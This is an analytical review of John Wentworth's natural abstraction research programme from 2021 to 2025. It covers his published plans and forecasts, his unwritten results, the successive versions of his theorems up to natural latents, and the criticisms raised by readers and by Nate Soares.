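The update for 2024, posted on 31 December, was the gloomiest. Wentworth reported that natural latents had fixed the biggest weakness in his mathematics, its handling of approximation. But he and Lorell had lost three to four months to a failed attempt at a product. He had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a paradigm, and now thought the chance of a good outcome was definitely below 50%. He and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves, and they reckoned they needed to become three to four times as productive to be on track. He also guessed that excitement about a new generation of reasoning models was overblown and that, if so, another slump in AI was likely within a year or so, but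 none had come by October 2026.

In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that the plan had not changed much in recent years. He divided the remaining theory into two approaches. The first is to study physical systems and ask which summaries suit them best. The second is to train neural networks on real-world data and look for regular patterns in how the networks represent it. He listed several open problems for the first, such as how high-level natural laws follow from low-level details, and called the second "much more wide open".

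By that account, the core theory was still unfinished a year after the date his private estimate implied. He had also dropped his plan to change course when AGI was two years away. He expected to keep working on foundational theory "until very late in the game", because people would need to understand the subject to tell useful AI-written research from rubbish.

The next edition would be due around the end of 2026. At least two posts by other people, *An Ontology of Representations: Limits of Universality* and *(Re)Discovering Natural Laws*, have already built on or responded to the last edition. Both are from 12 February 2026 and link to it.

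### What stayed out of the log

In the 2022 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth mentioned two experiments that he had not written up. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, but it "basically did not work". He also tried to calculate a local kind of abstraction in an image-generating network, which worked "quite well". He gave no data, code or description of the method for either experiment, although a reader asked in the comments which abstractions they had been looking for and how they had calculated them.

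Wentworth gave more detail about the image experiment two years later, again in the comments. A reader of the 2024 update asked how the experiment related to the failed product, which also used an image generator. Wentworth replied that the earlier network was a small one trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He said the two attempts had succeeded to about the same degree, but the standard was much higher the second time. In 2022 he had wanted to move anything in the image in any natural way, whereas in 2024 he wanted to move one person's head. Someone who read only the posts would have seen a success in 2022 and a failure in 2024, and thought that the method had got worse.

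Some of the theory is also missing. By late 2022 Wentworth had a general formula for natural abstractions and a proof of it that he found satisfying, but he described the work as "in need of a writeup". At the end of 2024 he mentioned more work that had no write-up at the time: a version of the second law of thermodynamics for embedded agents, some improvements to the theory of natural latents, and several small investigations that had produced nothing he could show.

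Other results became public only because somebody talked to Wentworth. While three researchers were preparing the 2023 distillation *Natural Abstractions*, he told them about a new, unposted version of one of his main theorems that dropped a restrictive assumption. They sketched it in their appendix as they understood it. He also told them that he saw little use in an existing academic approach to shared information because it deals with small systems, and he doubted that any definition with the properties he wanted would exist for those. Private conversation also led them to doubt whether one of his longest and most technical posts was relevant to natural abstractions at all.

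Wentworth sometimes relied on evidence he couldn't easily show to others. For example, he supported his claim that a paradigm was forming in 2022 by saying that he, Paul Christiano (a prominent alignment researcher) and Scott Garrabrant had all come to work on roughly the same problem. A commenter who couldn't see this in Garrabrant's recent posts asked which work Wentworth meant. He answered that Garrabrant hadn't published much on it yet, and that the two of them had occasionally discussed it in person.

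He withheld at least one argument on purpose. Under the same post, he gave some reasons for his forecast of when AGI would arrive, but declined to list the technical hurdles he thought remained because a clear list might help someone overcome them sooner. That is a reasonable precaution, though readers can't fully assess his forecast without the list.

Even with these gaps, the log covers failures in much more detail than most research groups do, but readers could easily mistake it for a complete record. Writing up a negative result takes days, and a researcher without assistants or a publication schedule will often prefer to spend them on the next idea. We can't tell how many other experiments went unmentioned.

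### Finding a way in

The three distillers thought it was hard to get an overview of the programme. Many posts add one small piece to earlier ones, and Wentworth stated most of the definitions, theorems and proofs informally. An inattentive reader of the posts could therefore easily confuse his proven results with conjectures or intuitions.

Wentworth's 19 posts in the index take about three hours to read in total by LessWrong's estimates, and half of them take seven minutes or less. The estimates are for ordinary prose and the mathematics takes longer, but a determined reader could get through the posts in a few days. It is harder to work out which claims still stand, because Wentworth tried several foundations for the theory between 2021 and 2023, and the index lists posts about the abandoned ones alongside posts about natural latents.

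The distillers found the most precise version of one of his main theorems in a comment. When he summarised the theorem in his September 2021 update, he left out an important qualification that had a whole section in the original post. Someone who read only the summary could easily have thought he had proved a stronger claim than he had.

Newcomers therefore had only imperfect introductions to choose from. The distillers recommended starting with *Public Static* but warned that it didn't cover his newer ideas. They suggested the AXRP interview as an alternative to reading the posts. Their own guide takes 45 minutes to read, with a 13-minute appendix and a separate document of proofs. The guide predates natural latents by nine months, so it doesn't cover them.

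A reader who reviewed the September 2021 update praised Wentworth for following his plan and keeping the community informed, but suggested that most people wait for the final report, whether it was positive or negative. Wentworth has since published more plans and theorems, but no final report on those tests.

The log has been more useful to people who wanted to know whether the programme was on course. In 2024 a commenter quoted Wentworth's remark from two years earlier about theory running ahead of practice, and said that they would now be worried. Wentworth replied that the difficulty of putting the theory into practice had been "pretty on-par" with his expectations, and that he worried more that findings about current networks would not apply to future ones. A year later another commenter argued that progress had not matched Wentworth's 2024 estimate of how close he and Lorell were to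 being on track. This commenter admitted that they had not followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024, so their verdict deserves some caution. Both commenters could make these comparisons only because Wentworth had published his forecasts, which he had not done with the eight-year estimate.

Forecasts are useful in this way only if they are specific. The most informative were the hope of working algorithms by mid-2022 and the expectation of a paradigm by the end of 2026, because the first clearly failed and Wentworth himself largely gave up on the second. The 40% forecast is harder to judge, since an event with a 40% chance will probably not happen. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth described the open problems in more detail than before but gave no odds or dates for solving them, so readers will find it harder to assess his progress at the end of 2026.

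## One theorem followed from post to post, 2021 to 2025

The theorems in the log are harder to score than the forecasts because Wentworth kept changing the definitions behind them. With each definition, he tried to make precise what the distillers called the redundant information hypothesis.

Between 2021 and 2025, Wentworth, later with Lorell, gave four descriptions of the information that lasts: information that reaches distant places, information that many parts of a system hold at once, the smallest latent variable that explains a pattern, and finally a natural latent.

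### Information at a distance

The Telephone theorem takes its name from the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is yes or no, and each whisper has a 10% chance of reversing it. After ten whispers the message is right about 55% of the time, and after twenty about 50.6%, which is hardly better than guessing.

In *The Telephone Theorem*, posted in 2021, Wentworth extended this to any chain of variables M₁ → M₂ → M₃ → …, where each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In one of his examples, someone tries to measure a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away, and the layers of air in between form the chain.

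He measured how much a later variable reveals about M₁ by their mutual information, the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Passing a message along can't add information about its starting point, so the mutual information with M₁ never rises along the chain. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and near that limit each further link loses almost nothing. Either all the information about M₁ disappears, or some of it passes through the later links almost perfectly.

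Wentworth then worked out what perfect transmission requires. If two neighbouring variables contain exactly the same information about M₁, a person who sees one must give every possible starting message the same probability as a person who sees the other. Call these sets of probabilities fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁). Perfect transmission then means that

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.

So some quantity can be calculated from either variable, always with the same result. The theorem follows from this. Along a chain of variables, any information about the start that survives in the limit is carried by quantities that stay exactly constant from one link to the next. Examples are the quantities that stay constant in a closed box of gas despite its chaotic motion.

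A quantity can be constant "in the limit" without being exactly constant at any finite stage, which Wentworth illustrated with string. In his example, someone cuts two pieces to match an original, each with an independent error of about a millimetre, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each of those pieces, and so on. No string exactly matches the one it was copied from, but the average length changes less and less because the errors in many strings mostly cancel. In the tenth round, with 1,024 strings, the new errors shift the average by only about a thirtieth of a millimetre.

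All the rounds together add an error of about one millimetre, so the latest strings still give a good estimate of the original however long the process goes on. If each string had only one copy, the errors would accumulate, and after 10,000 rounds the estimate would typically be off by about ten centimetres.

A reader's comment under the post, which they called an "uncharitable summary", reduces the theorem to two facts. You can predict M₁ from Mₙ as well as possible if you keep your full list of probabilities for M₁, and these lists eventually stop changing much. The first is true by definition, and the second holds because nobody can keep losing information forever. This summary seems fair. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs small summaries, but nothing in the proof makes the list small or turns it into something familiar like a temperature. If every player whispered an entire encyclopedia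 perfectly, all of it would survive.

The 2023 distillation *Natural Abstractions* states the theorem more carefully, and its proof also covers cases like the string, where the information keeps falling slightly without ever reaching its limit. The theorem still had two other defects. It described the end of an infinite chain, although people use concepts at ordinary distances. The summary also depended on the choice of chain, so moving away from a gear in one direction could give a different summary from moving away in another.

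### Redundancy and resampling

In February 2022 Wentworth described the lasting information without a chain. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* he asked what makes "pencil" a good concept, and answered that the world contains many pencils. You can learn from any of them that pencils usually have a graphite core, and use this to predict what is inside the others.

He made the idea exact with a procedure called resampling. Given the genomes of a large number of people, the procedure removes one and draws a replacement at random, using the probabilities that the remaining genomes imply. Where they all agree, the replacement will almost certainly agree too. Where 10% of them carry a mutation, the replacement has about a 10% chance of carrying it. The procedure then does the same to another genome, and continues for a long time. Whatever you can still work out about the original set is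 the redundant information, because at every step the other genomes must have held it.

The smallest example has two variables, a coin that has landed and a slip of paper recording the result. If you throw away either value, you can replace it using the other, so the result is never lost, however many times you do this. But if the slip has a 10% chance of being wrong, each replacement can introduce an error, and after a hundred replacements you know almost nothing about the original toss.

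Resampling removed the dependence on direction. Information that survives through many layers must be present in every one of them. Resampling one variable changes at most one layer, and the others still hold the information. So resampling should preserve whatever any chain of layers could carry, in one summary for the whole system. For Filan's house with two antennas, the summary would contain both broadcasts.

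Wentworth's argument still relied on infinitely many variables, because in most finite systems resampling eventually destroys all the information. In his example, a stick is measured a million times, with errors of about a millimetre, and then the stick's length and all the measurements are alternately resampled. The estimated length drifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre after 100 rounds, and by more than a centimetre after 100 million. Whether the length counts as redundant therefore depends on whether the number of measurements or the number of rounds goes to infinity faster.

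Wentworth wrote that he handled such subtleties "mainly by ignoring them" and hoped that a mathematician would clean them up. He aimed for a physicist's level of rigour and expected his proofs to contain subtle errors. Yet he ended the post by calling abstractability "basically proven". This was too generous, because he acknowledged in the same paragraph that he had not yet dealt with the summary's dimension, which is central to that claim. He later told the distillers that the proof of one supporting result was wrong.

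The definition was also too loose, because a fact could survive by being in only two variables. If two neighbouring atoms always moved together, their motion would count as redundant, though nobody would call it a useful concept. The distillers suggested resampling several variables at a time, so that only information present in many variables would survive.

### Minimal latents

Wentworth's third description, from December 2022, started with a mind trying to explain its observations. For example, seeing some trees helps you predict others, because trees share general features. A latent variable explains this pattern if, once you know its value, seeing some trees no longer helps you predict the others.

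Many latents with unnecessary information pass this test. A list of every tree you have seen would pass, because it leaves nothing to predict. Wentworth therefore looked for a minimal latent, one whose information about the trees is also present in every other latent that passes.

This leads back to redundancy. Suppose there are only two observed variables, X₁ and X₂. Once you know X₁, learning X₂ can't tell you anything more about X₁, so X₁ passes the test as a latent, and so does X₂. A minimal latent contains only information that every passing latent has, so all its information must be in both X₁ and X₂. With more variables, the same argument works if you leave out one variable at a time and use all the others as the latent.

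Minimal latents made sense for small systems as well as infinite ones, and they connected the mathematics to minds. If several agents each find their own way to explain the same trees, they must all have the minimal latent. Wentworth had already argued in the resampling post that when different intuitive descriptions turn out to be nearly equivalent, that is strong evidence of being on the right track. The equivalence is evidence that the definitions capture a single mathematical idea, but it doesn't show whether brains or neural networks use that idea. The distillers considered even the equivalence informal.

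A more practical problem was that the conditions also had to hold exactly. Real trees are never perfectly independent given any short list of general facts, and nobody can infer such a list perfectly from a single tree. If a small violation could ruin the result, the theory would apply to almost nothing. In May 2023, Wentworth wrote in *The Lightcone Theorem* that the Telephone theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half, and he proposed replacing it.

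### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell presented natural latents in the December 2023 post *Natural Latents*. To handle approximation, they gave each condition an error measured in bits and tracked the errors through the proofs.

The definition has since become stricter. In its current form, for two observed variables X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ (the Greek capital lambda) is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

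P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which means that you can recover Λ from either variable alone. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The approximate versions allow small errors, which are zero in the exact case. The mediation error m is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the mutual information that X₁ and X₂ still share once you know Λ. The redundancy error r is the larger of the entropies H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), which measure the uncertainty about Λ that remains after you have seen only one of the variables.

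Mediation requires Λ to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, and redundancy keeps out anything that is in only one of them. For two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, temperature very nearly meets both conditions. You can measure it in either chunk, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from the motion of those in the other.

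Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value whether you compute it from X₁ or from X₂, and knowing that value makes the two independent. Two flips of a coin with an unknown bias don't have even an approximate natural latent. The flips are independent given the bias, but nobody can work out the bias from one flip.

The weaker 2023 version of redundancy required X₁ and X₂ to give the same information about Λ, but did not require that information to determine Λ's value. A latent could therefore contain irrelevant noise. For a thousand flips of a coin, the bias could be a natural latent, and so could the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. The proofs also needed an extra assumption to rule out odd relationships between the latents, and Wentworth and Lorell satisfied this assumption by sampling a new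 value of the latent from its probability distribution given the observations.

They added a fix to the post in June 2024. If the observations almost determine each of two natural latents, neither can contain much noise, and each almost determines the other. Wentworth wrote about such latents the following month in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. A reply in the comments under *Natural Latents* gives another reason to prefer a strict condition. If you can recover the latent from any one observation, the approximations are much tighter.

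*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, from June 2024, returns to resampling to find a natural latent from only the probabilities of the observations. It proposes resampling every variable once, simultaneously, each from its probabilities given the others, and using the result as the latent. If any latent meets the conditions to within some error, this one should meet them to within a somewhat larger error that you can calculate. Wentworth and Lorell had listed a version of this claim as a conjecture six months earlier. Because the method doesn't need infinitely many steps, the question of which limit to take first doesn't arise.

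### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

The September 2025 paper, also called *Natural Latents*, applies these definitions to a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Two theories can agree on every prediction and still describe what lies behind the observations in completely different terms. Wentworth and Lorell asked when an agent can be sure that its concepts will carry over to another agent's theory.

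They imagined two agents, Alice and Bob, who use probability to model the same environment. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Otherwise Bob's latent can be anything. Alice wants a guarantee that someone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers.

The main result is that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. In the approximate case, write A for Alice's latent and B for Bob's. Let r be the redundancy error of A, and m the mediation error of B. Then

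H(A | B) ≤ m + 2r.

In words, the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once you know Bob's is at most Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error.

The proof uses the fact that X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know B, so B must contain any information they share. Alice's latent is shared information, because you can read it off either variable, so B must contain it.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this by manipulating diagrams of which variables depend on which, though *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* offers a shorter proof in the language of information theory. The bound is easy to check in that language. Suppose you know B and want to know A. Looking at X₁ as well would leave you with at most r bits of uncertainty, because X₁ alone nearly determines A. What remains is to limit how much X₁ could tell you about A that B had not already told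 you:

I(A; X₁ | B) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | B) + I(A; X₁ | X₂, B) ≤ m + r.

The first term on the right is Bob's mediation error. The second is at most r, because X₂ nearly determines A and X₁ adds little information about it. Adding the two gives m + 2r.

The "only if" half has an even shorter proof. Bob can choose any latent that makes X₁ and X₂ independent, and X₁ does this. If Alice's guarantee covers that choice, you must be able to work out her latent from X₁ alone. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so you must be able to work it out from X₂ alone too, and these two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

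This half is correct, but it depends on the guarantee covering every possible Bob, including one who explains the world by memorising half of it. A real mind with limited memory probably wouldn't do that, so Alice might be able to translate an unnatural concept into the terms of the people and machines she actually meets, though she couldn't prove it in advance.

The bound doesn't involve Alice's own mediation error, since translation doesn't require her latent to mediate. A latent that always had the same value would pass the redundancy test and translate into anything, but Bob would learn nothing from it. If Alice's latent also mediates, it has to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ share, which makes it worth translating. If Bob's latent is natural as well, each latent determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different labels.

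Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the result to check whether a concept is likely to carry over to a later theory. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new one uses different hidden variables to explain everything that links those parts. Any natural latent of the old theory must then be a function of the new variables.

### A coin with two possible biases

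Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both biases equally likely. The first ten flips are X₁, the next ten are X₂, and the bias is Λ.

Mediation holds exactly (m = 0) because the coin's bias is the only connection between the two batches. Before you know the bias, seeing eight heads in the first batch makes you expect about eight in the second, and the batches share about 0.88 bits of information on average. Once you know that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, you expect eight heads in the second batch whatever happened in the first.

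Redundancy holds only approximately, because a batch of ten flips removes most but not all of the one bit of uncertainty about the bias. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% bias by four, and each tail divides them by four. After k heads in ten flips, the odds are therefore 16^(k − 5) to 1. Seven heads give odds of 256 to 1, six give 16 to 1, and five give even odds.

To find the average uncertainty that remains, multiply the uncertainty after each result by how often that result occurs:

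- five heads occur 2.6% of the time and leave 1 bit;
- four or six heads occur 9.4% of the time and leave 0.32 bits;
- three or seven heads occur 20.2% of the time and leave 0.037 bits;
- all the other results together add about 0.001 bits to the average.

The total is about 0.065 bits, so r ≈ 0.065. Someone who guessed the more likely bias after one batch would be wrong about 2% of the time.

Now suppose that Bob has some other latent that exactly explains the connection between the batches. By the theorem, anyone who knew its value would have at most 2 × 0.065 = 0.13 bits of uncertainty left about the bias. If Bob had simply memorised the first batch, the true figure would be 0.065 bits, well within the bound. Larger batches improve the guarantee quickly:

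| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty left about the bias after one batch (bits) | Bound on uncertainty given Bob's latent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.0056 | 0.011 |
| 40 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

With one flip per batch the bound is useless, because the bias had only one bit of uncertainty to begin with. From ten flips on, each extra flip reduces the remaining uncertainty by about a fifth.

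This works so well because the coin has only two possible biases and they are far apart. If the bias could be any number between 0 and 1, no finite batch would determine it exactly, and the redundancy error would be infinite. The weaker 2023 condition doesn't fully solve this, because a second batch of the same size narrows your estimate by a factor of about 1.4, which is worth about half a bit however large the batches are. You could round the bias to make it easier to recover, but the rounded value would no longer explain everything the batches share. Wentworth and Lorell include a die of unknown bias among their informal examples of natural latents, but it is a rougher example than it first appears.

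Their own numerical example avoids this difficulty. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch. The two medians nearly always agree unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. By the theorem, the coin's bias must then determine the median to within about 0.12 bits. The median is a redundant fact about the flips, but it isn't a natural latent, because a yes-or-no answer carries far too little information to mediate between the batches.

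### What the paper adds, and what it leaves open

The Carol example first appeared in the 2023 post, with Alice and Bob doing the flipping and the same computer calculation and answer. Much of the paper likewise first appeared in earlier posts. The 2023 post also contained the pipe argument and the trick of letting Bob choose X₁ or X₂, and the trick goes back to minimal latents.

The paper puts this material in one place with the current definitions. A reader of the posts has to know that redundancy meant one thing in 2023 and something stricter later, and has to open a separate post to find the rules for the diagrams. The paper has full statements of both theorems, and its appendices prove each rule and track the errors. It also proves more with fewer assumptions, because the stricter redundancy condition replaces the extra assumption from 2023. A reader can check the whole argument in an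 afternoon without knowing the earlier versions.

It is weaker as a guide to related work. Its five references include Quine's article, a textbook on causality and a blog post about merging neural networks, but none covers the academic research on shared information that the distillers had discussed with Wentworth in 2023. A specialist in information theory would have to work out alone how much of the result is new.

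The theorem does not yet establish the hypothesis about real minds, partly because it assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂ and give exactly the same probabilities to what they will observe. The error terms allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for disagreement about predictions.

Small disagreements can matter a great deal. Suppose Alice is certain that a 1,000-bit file and its backup are identical, while Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that the backup is random junk. The contents are a perfect natural latent under Alice's beliefs, but under Bob's, someone who has only the backup still lacks about ten bits of information about the original, on average. Alice and Bob could easily fail to notice that they disagree.

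One LessWrong reviewer thought the 2023 post deserved to be remembered as a classic, but raised several problems. One was that Wentworth had not explained how to pick out the X variables from a continuous stream of experience. Another was that an agent with plenty of computing power might replace the concept of a tree with a complete catalogue of tree types. The catalogue would still contain the information about trees in general, so the theorem would hold, but a researcher looking inside the agent might find nothing that corresponds to "tree". The reviewer also considered it an open question which environments contain many natural latents.

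Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect that minds will use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that captures everything one part of the world reveals about another, so it should suit a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from any single part, so it should suit a system that can't rely on all its inputs. They present both points as intuitions and say that this question was not the paper's main focus. The 2025 theorems apply to agents whose latents already meet certain conditions, and the proof doesn't involve learning, so they are not the convergence theorems that Wentworth wanted in 2021.

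## Readers' criticism of the programme's direction, and what it changed

In the comments under Wentworth's April 2021 announcement, readers were already questioning whether different minds converge on the same concepts. Some doubted that theorems about convergence would help much with alignment, because minds may be least likely to share the concepts that people care about most.

### Trees, justice and the number zero

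John Maxwell liked the research but thought the strong form of the hypothesis was "pretty much false". Languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently, although human brains are nearly identical. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. We may lack other concepts that a superintelligent system would find just as obvious, and then we would have trouble understanding it.

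Maxwell suggested splitting the hypothesis in two: the useful abstraction hypothesis, that short summaries work well, and the unique abstraction hypothesis, that each phenomenon has only one natural summary. Wentworth's sled example supports the useful version, but alignment gets much easier only if the unique version is true, and the existence of rival scientific schools counts against it. Maxwell also thought that the social sciences, where short summaries do badly, might be the best model for human values.

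He saw another way for an AI system to learn human concepts. If its training data includes pictures with English captions, it has to learn the concepts behind the English words to predict the captions, whether or not those concepts are natural.

A second reader said that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice probably also depends on people's social instincts, which are complicated and were shaped by many accidents over a long evolutionary history. Game theory might supply some natural concepts related to justice, but this reader didn't expect them to capture everything people mean by the word.

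Wentworth replied that a mind's needs do affect which concepts it uses. For example, a tribe on an island near the equator may never need the concept of snow. But he claimed that the available concepts form a roughly discrete set. Two people may draw finer or coarser distinctions between kinds of snow, but they won't have intuitive concepts of snow that differ only slightly. This is why a few examples are enough for one person to learn what another means by a word.

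Wentworth's examples in the reply were snow, trees and wood, so he left justice unexplained. But he agreed with the same reader that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it. This may be the best answer about justice, though he didn't apply it to that case. An AI system that has to predict court cases, strikes and family arguments needs some grasp of what people mean by justice, even if the concept arose by accident.

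A third reader argued that concepts depend on the job someone is doing. The reader's first example was traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of their journey by picturing a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency landing place, although it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty with Western maps. The second example was American property law, which once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. Lawmakers changed the concept of ownership after the aeroplane was invented.

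Wentworth answered that values help determine which concepts a mind picks from the set, but not which ones the set contains. He thought the property example showed only that people are bad at writing down definitions of concepts they already have.

Another reader asked why concepts shouldn't vary continuously with a system's values, training and senses. Wentworth replied by comparing learning concepts to sorting points on a chart. If the points form six clear clumps, different programs will draw slightly different boundaries, but they will find the six clumps, or perhaps two or three larger groups, with no smooth range of groupings in between.

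This is a good answer if the world's data comes in well-separated clumps, as trees arguably do. For justice, it assumes what the second reader had questioned. Even if the natural abstractions form a discrete set, two minds may choose different concepts from it. The navigators and the mapmakers had the same kind of brain and could both have been using natural abstractions, yet they struggled to understand each other.

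The theory later gave Wentworth's reply some mathematical support. Two natural latents of the same parts determine each other, so a slightly different concept can't also be a natural latent of those parts. But people in different trades may divide the world into different parts.

Wentworth came closest to changing direction on this point in late 2022, when he stopped aiming directly at human values and began asking which targets an AI system could naturally express. This change is consistent with the worry about justice, but there is no evidence that the 2021 comments prompted it. No later post seems to work through justice as an example.

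### Soares's review

Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, published a review of Wentworth's work in 2023. He was a sympathetic critic because he had independently come to the same basic hope at MIRI some years before.

Soares explained the hope with a box of gas whose particles are numbered. Calculating the velocity of particle 57 after a long time takes near-perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and enough computing power. Anyone without both, whether a human physicist or a superintelligence, can do no better than the same standard probability distribution, which depends on the average energy per particle. Extra intelligence doesn't improve the prediction until it is enough to simulate the whole box, and Soares called the region in between a "vast barren plateau".

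Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis depends on whether "tree" and "window" are at least a little like energy in this respect, as its supporters hope. In a later discussion, one critic argued that a powerful AI system will aim for much smaller prediction errors than human concepts allow. Smaller errors aren't possible for the gas, but there may be much better concepts than "tree". Wentworth himself has given about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right to reject the hypothesis.

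Soares was able to question Wentworth at length, both in long online discussions and on a shared flight across the United States that airline problems stretched to about 36 hours. He then spent about a year trying to write a proper review, but didn't finish it and published what he had. He thought Wentworth had good intuitions but found his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming".

Soares's clearest example was about markets. Wentworth had claimed that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a market can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. Alice refuses. The next deal reverses the roles, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both, each would be $2 better off. Soares pointed out that capable traders would take both deals and even things out between themselves, or sign a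 contract before they knew who would benefit. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, but only after Soares reduced the abstract objection to this small case.

Soares's comments on natural abstraction concentrated on the resampling theorem. He tried to build small examples to understand it and learned that it applied only to infinitely many variables. He then found an infinite example in which the result was not the limit of the results for larger and larger finite cases. He could therefore learn nothing about windows from the theorem, because there are only finitely many of them. He already knew how to identify energy in a well-behaved gas and wanted help with messier things.

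He also doubted that the theorem led towards usable concepts, even if someone repaired it. He asked Wentworth about this, and Wentworth referred him to a generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. It shows that if a short summary of some data keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity, the probabilities must have a particular, convenient mathematical form.

Wentworth thought such summaries would exist whenever the unknown quantity was itself small. Soares replied that the theorem assumes the summary exists, and that a small quantity doesn't guarantee one. Suppose you measure a star's position many times. If the errors follow a bell curve of known width, you need to keep only the average and the number of measurements. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, in which very large errors are much more common, you have to keep every measurement to avoid losing information,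 even though the position is just as simple.

Wentworth conceded the point in their online chat. He called it "a great big gap in the current theorems" and admitted that he kept forgetting the difference between the quantity and the summary. The gap was serious because the programme needs to explain why a person can learn so much about trees from a brief look at a few.

Soares's objection about human values was more of a guess. He expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow a very large number of natural abstractions, so the ones a mind noticed would depend heavily on its design, training and goals. Wentworth, who had read a draft of the review, told Soares he had written another post largely to answer this objection.

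In the comments, Wentworth said the conversations took place when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, "partially thanks to your input". He seems to have meant that Soares helped to bring the estimate down. He said he had "definitely underestimated" how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases, but doubted that this fully explained why he and Soares saw the work so differently.

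The programme later changed in the way Soares wanted. Natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell presented at the end of 2023, work for finite systems and allow for errors. Soares doesn't deserve all the credit, since the three distillers had made the same objection. Wentworth replied to them that he had already been concentrating on finite cases for a couple of months, though he had started doing so well after his conversations with Soares.

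The gap about summaries is still open. The 2025 theorem shows what follows if a natural latent exists, but not when one should exist or when it will be easy to infer. The 2025 edition of *The Plan* acknowledges a related weakness in the theory, which describes what information has to pass between parts of a system but covers much less about how to represent it.

### Is abstraction the main bottleneck?

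The distillers cite an objection from Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe. He argued that the programme doesn't focus on the most important bottlenecks in alignment. He could be right even if all the programme's theorems were true and every mind used the same concepts.

One reader's later comment on the 2025 plan drew a distinction that helps explain how. An AI system might have an excellent concept of human values without anyone being able to make it pursue them, just as a spy can understand a country's values perfectly and still work for its enemies. If the hard part is making the system pursue those values, finding the concept is useful but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

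Wentworth has mostly defended his choice with the robust-bottleneck argument. In the 2023 edition of *The Plan*, he added that he wasn't really trying to make any single plan happen.

The distillers questioned whether the theory would help with interpretability, because they thought researchers were already making progress by tracing how a network transforms inputs that people understand. Wentworth answered that a trained network is itself a complete circuit and anyone can look at its inputs, so interpretability would already be solved if having the circuit and understandable inputs were enough. He added that researchers had mostly succeeded with very small circuits, such as edge detectors in image networks, and that their methods worked badly in the later layers. One of the distillers agreed with this but was still unsure how he would use a theory of abstraction in practice.

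Wentworth's reply about the foundations of agency was harder to assess. The distillers found it plausible that abstraction matters for defining values, but weren't convinced that it was a necessary or even a good first step. Wentworth agreed that the case shouldn't be clear to outsiders yet. He thought people would see it only after trying and failing to solve the foundational problems themselves, and repeatedly finding that they needed a theory of abstraction.

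That may be true, since researchers often learn which problems matter from experience they can't easily put into words. But a sceptical reader could check the claim only by spending months on the same problems. Byrnes's argument has not visibly changed the direction of the work. The 2025 plan still describes natural abstraction as the bottleneck for the widest range of plans.

### The missing theory of learning

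A reader who reviewed the distillation thought the programme needed to engage more with learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can learn from data. If the claim is that all minds learn the same abstractions, researchers need to know how many examples and how much computation it takes to learn each one.

This is a strong objection, because the definition of a natural latent ignores both difficulties. Suppose someone encrypts the same message twice with the same public key, using fresh random numbers each time. Each encrypted copy determines the message, and once you know the message, knowing one copy doesn't help you predict the other. The message is therefore an exact natural latent of the two copies, but no realistic learner will find it if the encryption is good.

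Everyday objects such as trees aren't encrypted, so their natural latents may all be easy to learn. Someone would have to show this, because the proofs about natural latents don't cover it. Maxwell made a similar suggestion in 2021, when he told Wentworth that a theorem about convergence might need assumptions about a learner's built-in preferences.

Singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings, finally appears in the 2025 plan. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the theory, "or something like it", is probably necessary for studying how networks represent the world. They added that it doesn't directly answer their main question, and they didn't mention the reviewer.

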